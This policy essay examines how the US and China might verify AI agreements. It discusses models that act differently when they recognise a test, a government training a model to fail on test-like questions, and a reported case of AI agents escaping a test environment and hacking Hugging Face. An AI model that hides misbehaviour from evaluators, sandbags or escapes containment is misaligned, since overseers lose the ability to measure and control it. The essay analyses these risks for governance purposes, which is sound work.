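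A model that recognises a test won't necessarily act differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who looked for a gap in how readily 25 models complied with requests and found one above 1% in only five. However, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). The evaluator considered its own results unreliable because the model had so often remarked that it was being tested.

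A model could badly distort test results even if it didn't recognise every test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. In 1,000 tests, evaluators would see about five cases of misbehaviour instead of 50, so they would detect the problem but underestimate its frequency tenfold. If the model recognised every test, they would see no misbehaviour at all.

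A certified evaluation hides the questions from the developer, but the model still has to read them, so a government that wanted to cheat could train the model to fail whenever a question looked like a test. Evaluators could respond by using requests from real users, which would be harder to recognise as tests but would expose those users' data.

### Compared with chemical plants and biological laboratories

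AI models are a hard case on both of Vaynman and Volpe's measures, distinguishability and integration. A model that finds software flaws for a bank's security team can also find them for an attacker, and offices, laboratories and armies may all use the same model. This would put AI models in the "dead zone" with biotechnology.

Chemical plants are easier to inspect than AI models, because a plant has to change its equipment or materials before it can make a weapon. A model can help with both a vaccine and a weapon without being changed. Biological laboratories are a closer match to AI, because bacteria, like model weights, are easy to copy.

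AI models are easier to inspect than biological samples in one way. Someone who takes a sample of a valuable strain may be able to grow it, but an evaluator can test a model inside an enclave without getting the weights. This testing has the same limitation as the chemical inspectors' restricted library search, because evaluators won't find an ability they don't test for.

The comparison also fails in a way that hurts inspectors, because neither nerve agents nor bacteria behave differently when someone is testing them.

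### The American framework

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, created a voluntary system for testing advanced models before release. The National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decides which models the system covers, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order says that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

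The government has put more pressure on companies than the word "voluntary" suggests. On 12 June it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the president, argues that companies now effectively need government permission.

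The White House finished the framework around the start of August but didn't publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details, which left American allies unsure what it contained. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the text. On 30 October the government told the group it was withholding all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework, partly on national security grounds, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

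The American government may learn a great deal about American models from this system, but China gets almost nothing it can rely on. China can't see the tests, which concentrate on hacking, and the agency running them spies on China. A favourable verdict might be honest, but China would have to take a rival's word for it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it isn't clear whether companies in the framework may share their models with other governments.

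### The European rules

The EU's rules are public and compulsory. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document how they built and tested them. Providers of the most capable models must also look for serious risks and reduce them, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. Much of the evidence comes from the companies. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that under the Code, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, each provider's own safety framework describes who is responsible for managing risk.

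The European Commission can now check what AI providers report. On 2 August 2026, its AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models and order changes. It can fine a provider 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A Commission spokesman said in September that it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

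The EU has leverage similar to that of the ports that inspected tankers. It can examine an American or Chinese company's model without asking Washington or Beijing, because the company wants to sell in Europe. China would probably find a European assessment of an American model more credible than an American assessment, since the EU didn't build the model and has often fined American technology companies. But China might still doubt the EU's independence, because most of its members are American allies.

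The EU's capacity is a more immediate problem. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers took effect. The office must also protect trade secrets, so other governments might see its conclusions without the evidence behind them. The Act doesn't apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, the systems a rival would most want to check.

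## Should an AI treaty wait for verification?

Nobody can yet verify a limit on training runs or a ban on dangerous models well enough to satisfy a suspicious rival. A government that wants an AI treaty soon must either sign one it can't fully check or wait for better checks. In the autumn of 2026, the United States and China reached several small agreements on AI without waiting for better checks.

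### What the two governments agreed

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face had reported the attack a week earlier without knowing whose AI was responsible (Cameron, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, 2026).

On 20 September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed to China a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). The two countries kept chip export controls out of those talks, according to Stanciuc (2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

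At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese version, and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American one. The two versions match closely, except that the White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while Xinhua called it AI.

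Neither announcement defines an incident. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A week later, Bessent was still planning to propose a notification process, according to Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026). So the two governments had agreed on a line of communication but not on a duty to use it. On the ladder of oversight, this is consultation, one rung below a notification duty.

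Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the promise. The first is that humans take part in "any military decisions", and the second is that neither side launches a "major military operation" without a human. If a general ordered an attack and software then chose every target, that would break the first version but not the second.

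The Chinese account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi wanted AI to stay under human control, but mentions no promise about military decisions. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week later, neither government had explained how the military promise would work.

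Each government can check whether the dialogue takes place and whether someone answers the line, but not whether the other government has kept quiet about an incident, unless the harm spreads. The military promise is even harder to check, because a drone that waits for a person's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't. Even after an attack, the main evidence that a person had approved it would be the attacker's own records.

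The July incident may have helped bring about the autumn agreements, but the only evidence for this is that it came first. Neither announcement mentions it. Bessent attributed China's increased interest to a different event, in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic. American and Chinese officials had also discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, long before the break-in.

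### The case for agreeing first

The incident channel could be useful even though nobody can verify how governments use it. Suppose an American AI agent escaped and broke into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials might mistake this for a deliberate attack and retaliate, so the American government would have a strong reason to warn them. Washington and Moscow had a similar reason to keep their 1963 hotline working.

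The warning would help only if China believed it, and China might doubt it because a government that had attacked on purpose could also call the attack an accident. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent was attacking it but not who was running the agent. The two governments could agree in advance which records a warning should include, such as the agent's instructions and a log of what it did. That would add a little verification to an agreement that began without any.

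Supporters of agreeing first expect agreements to grow in this way. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, covers an October discussion at the Brookings Institution in Washington. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and adding to it over time. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought technical exchanges could make AI safer without binding limits. For example, the two countries could compare ways to contain a model during a test, or ways to test models that behave differently when they detect a test.

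James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage. He argued that the US and Chinese governments see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. If that is right, weak agreements may have to come first because they would produce some of the data. Five years of incident reports would show negotiators which accidents are common and which cross borders.

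Weak agreements sometimes grow stronger, but not always. European states agreed to notify each other of military manoeuvres and added inspections 11 years later. The Vienna Convention on ozone led to the Montreal Protocol in two and a half years. But the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors after more than half a century.

### Do governments keep promises that nobody enforces?

The case for agreeing first is stronger if governments usually keep their promises. Abram Chayes, a former chief lawyer at the State Department, and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that they do. The book gives three reasons: governments negotiate treaties that suit their interests, they feel some obligation to keep their word, and officials find it easier to follow a rule than to reconsider it every time.

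Chayes and Chayes argued that most treaty violations have causes other than a decision to cheat. The wording may be unclear, the government may lack money, skill or control over its companies, or the required changes may take longer than the treaty allows. They therefore recommended reporting, discussion and technical help, and thought sanctions were rarely worthwhile.

Some AI problems fit this description. Bessent complained that anyone in the world can import powerful Chinese models without guardrails. Once a company has published a model's weights, its government can't recall the copies, even if it wants to. A government that had promised to prevent misuse would then fail because it lacked control over the copies, and threatening it would achieve little.

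George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, who credited penalties for the tanker owners' compliance, replied that high compliance rates are weak evidence that treaties work. They measured a treaty's depth by how much it changes what governments do, compared with what they would have done without it. If 100 governments promise not to do something that 95 of them never intended to do, compliance will be at least 95% even if the promise changes nobody's behaviour.

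Researchers have tested part of this dispute using an International Monetary Fund rule in which governments promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that signed up to the rule mostly kept it. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that much of the apparent effect arose because governments already likely to comply were more likely to sign. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared signers with similar governments that hadn't signed, and still found an effect. Signing seems to change behaviour, though by less than the raw compliance rate suggests.

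The November promise on military AI is probably shallow in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, because few generals want software to decide when to start a war. Even if both countries kept it for 10 years, that would be weak evidence that they would keep a limit on training runs, which would require them to give up something they want.

Neither side in the dispute recommends doing without information. A government can't help another comply, or punish it, without knowing that something has gone wrong. A rough self-report may be enough for a government to send technical help, but a penalty requires evidence that will persuade other governments.

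A Cold War case shows how the two approaches can work together. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty didn't allow one. The two governments argued about it for years, partly in a commission that the treaty had set up for such questions. The United States said it would not conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons while the radar stood. In 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. Patient discussion and the threat probably both contributed, but the United States could raise the violation only because its satellites had found the radar.

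### The case for verification first

The most direct argument for waiting is that a rival may sign and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. A secret training run could give a country a large advantage. Employees and journalists could also expose a secret project more easily in the United States than in China, so an unverified limit might bind the United States more tightly.

An unverified promise can also do harm by making a government careless. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival will secretly develop a dangerous system, and that this would do 20 units of damage to a well-defended country. The expected loss is 10 units. Now suppose a treaty halves the chance to 25%, but the country trusts it and neglects its defences, so a violation would do 60 units of damage. The expected loss rises to 15 units. The country would be better off only if the treaty cut the chance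 of a violation below one in six.

This hasn't happened with the 2026 agreements. The United States announced tighter limits on Chinese access to AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent had said in October that the country should worry more about "resilience and defense". A government that knows a promise is unverified can discount it. False assurance is more likely to affect voters and legislators, who may hear that there is a treaty but not what it leaves out.

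Politicians may also treat a weak agreement as the end of the matter. The 1963 test ban may have had this effect by easing public alarm about fallout. The two presidents did return to AI in November, after the September agreement, but what they produced then was, if anything, less specific.

The American government has also shown little interest in making the agreements stronger. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Agreeing now and adding checks later depends on governments wanting the checks later, and the American government has already said it opposes much of what they might involve.

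Waiting for verification can also leave governments with no treaty. In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority with its own inspectors. It offered to give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing bombs before setting up controls. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

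The real obstacle in 1946 may have been reluctance on both sides, not the order of steps. Stalin wanted a bomb, and many Americans were in no hurry to give theirs up. A government that doesn't want an agreement can always insist on an order of steps that its rival is sure to reject.

### Different promises, different timing

The arguments for signing early and for waiting for verification apply to different kinds of promise. The most important difference is how much a government could gain by secretly breaking the promise.

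| Promise | Gain from breaking it secretly | Evidence available to the other side | Sensible timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn of an incident that reaches the other country | Usually small | The victim's own records | Agree now |
| Report an incident contained at home | Moderate: it hides flaws and new abilities | Leaks and whistleblowers | Agree now, but expect gaps |
| Keep a human in charge of major military operations | Small in peacetime, perhaps large in a fast-moving war | Very little | Agree now, but don't rely on it |
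| Limit the largest training runs | Large | Partial, with methods still in development | Agree only with checks |

### Preparing the checks in advance

Governments could start developing ways to verify an AI treaty now, as the Group of Scientific Experts did for the test ban, instead of signing an unverified limit or doing nothing until the technology is ready. A plan would then be ready if a crisis made a treaty politically possible.

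For AI, the most useful preparation would be a joint test in which one team hides an undeclared training run and another tries to find it. The number of trials matters because even if the inspectors found the hidden run in all 30 of 30 trials, their true detection rate could be as low as about 90%. They would also need trials with nothing hidden, to learn how often they raise false alarms. Researchers could start on ordinary rented chips, which hold no secrets worth protecting.

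The current dialogue comes close to this but doesn't include it. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that the two sides expected to compare ways of testing models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also lists shared testing methods among its aims. Such exchanges may help each country make its own models safer, but neither would have to prove anything to the other.

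A government can begin trial inspections without a foreign partner. It could send its own officials into one of its data centres, have them act as foreign inspectors, and record every secret they picked up. British officials did this at military sites before the chemical weapons treaty. The exercise would show companies which equipment to cover or move, and it would replace some general fears about spying with a list of specific problems.

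Drafting a text forces people to settle definitions while nobody is under pressure. The incident channel already needs a definition of an incident. A draft might define it as an AI system gaining access, without its operator's approval, to another organisation's computers, and require a first warning within 24 hours of discovery. The deadline would have to run from discovery because, in the July case, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agent only after the victim had made the attack public.

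Governments can also include a review clause that commits them to reconsider verification on a fixed date. The clause's value depends on who can block a change. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the decision binds every member. Reviews of the Biological Weapons Convention work by consensus, so one government can block inspections.

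In a treaty between two parties, neither can outvote the other. They could instead set the agreement to expire unless they add verification by a certain date. This creates pressure to add it, but may leave them with no agreement, as happened when New START expired in February 2026.

Another option is to keep the promise in force but make a benefit, such as chip sales, depend on the checks. Chip sales may be losing their appeal to China, though. It can already buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence, but Bessent says it has ordered few because it is trying to build its own, according to AsiaOne. He also thinks China is many years behind in chips, so it might still want Nvidia's best ones.

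### A disaster that leaves no time

Preparing a treaty for the next crisis assumes that governments will still be able to negotiate afterward. An AI disaster might be too severe or move too fast for that. Even a smaller one could make negotiation harder if governments blamed each other for it. Only measures already in force would help with a disaster that nobody can recover from.

This objection is sound, and it is an argument against waiting for a crisis as well as against waiting for perfect checks. Inspectors could reach Syria quickly in 2013 because their agency already existed, and AI has no such agency. If governments began installing monitoring equipment only after a disaster, a 29-day training run already under way could finish before the equipment was in place.

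Governments could reduce the delay by installing some of the equipment in advance. A few data centres in each country could run the monitors on unimportant work without sending the results abroad. After a disaster, the two governments could decide within days whether to share the data. The preparation would also have to include training staff and agreeing on how to investigate a suspicious result.

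### A decisive lead

A country that expects to win a race in AI has less reason to accept limits. Suppose two countries are competing for a prize worth 100. The winner gets all of it, while an agreement would give each country 50. If racing carries no danger, either country will refuse the agreement if it thinks its chance of winning is above 50%. If racing carries a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, a country whose chance of winning without a disaster is *p* can expect 0.8 × 100 × *p* from racing. It will then refuse the agreement only if it thinks *p* is above 62.5%. If the chance of disaster is 40%, that threshold rises to about 83%.

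A disaster or near miss could therefore make agreement easier by convincing both sides that racing is dangerous, even if it doesn't change who is ahead. But both governments can be too confident of winning. If each puts its own chance at 65% and the danger at 20%, at least one must be wrong about its chance, yet both will refuse to agree.

The present gap between American and Chinese models looks fairly small. Bloomberg Intelligence, cited by China Daily, estimated that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3% on benchmark scores in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. Benchmark scores don't measure differences in chips or unreleased models. Still, neither government could easily be sure of winning based on that figure.

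The American government says it wants to keep its lead, and Trump has argued that slowing down would help China catch up. This is a reason to prepare for verification early, because until it's clear who will be ahead, both countries have some interest in checks that would protect whichever falls behind. A country that has pulled far ahead might still want to inspect its rival, but it would see less need to open its own data centres in return.

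### Demands for perfect verification

Opponents of an AI treaty could insist on near-perfect checks and ask for more after each improvement, much as some American opponents of a complete test ban did.

It helps if governments agree on the standard before the results come in. They could require, for example, that the checks have a 90% chance of finding a hidden run of a stated size within two weeks, with no more than one false alarm a year. Anyone who thinks 90% is too low would then have to give a higher figure and explain why it's needed. Someone who can't name any acceptable figure would object to the treaty however good the checks were.

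Demanding near-perfect checks can be reasonable. If one hidden training run could give a country a permanent advantage, a 10% chance of missing it may be too high. But critics who reject a treaty for this reason should also explain why having no treaty, and therefore no agreed checks, would be safer. Sometimes they have a good answer, such as that the treaty would expose secrets or slow defensive work.

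Preparation can also become an excuse for delay. A government that wants no limits can support research on verification indefinitely and call every result preliminary. To make this harder, the United States and China could set a date by which they will publish the results of their joint tests and vote on whether to begin a limited trial at real data centres. Either could still vote no, but it would have to do so publicly, with the test results already published.
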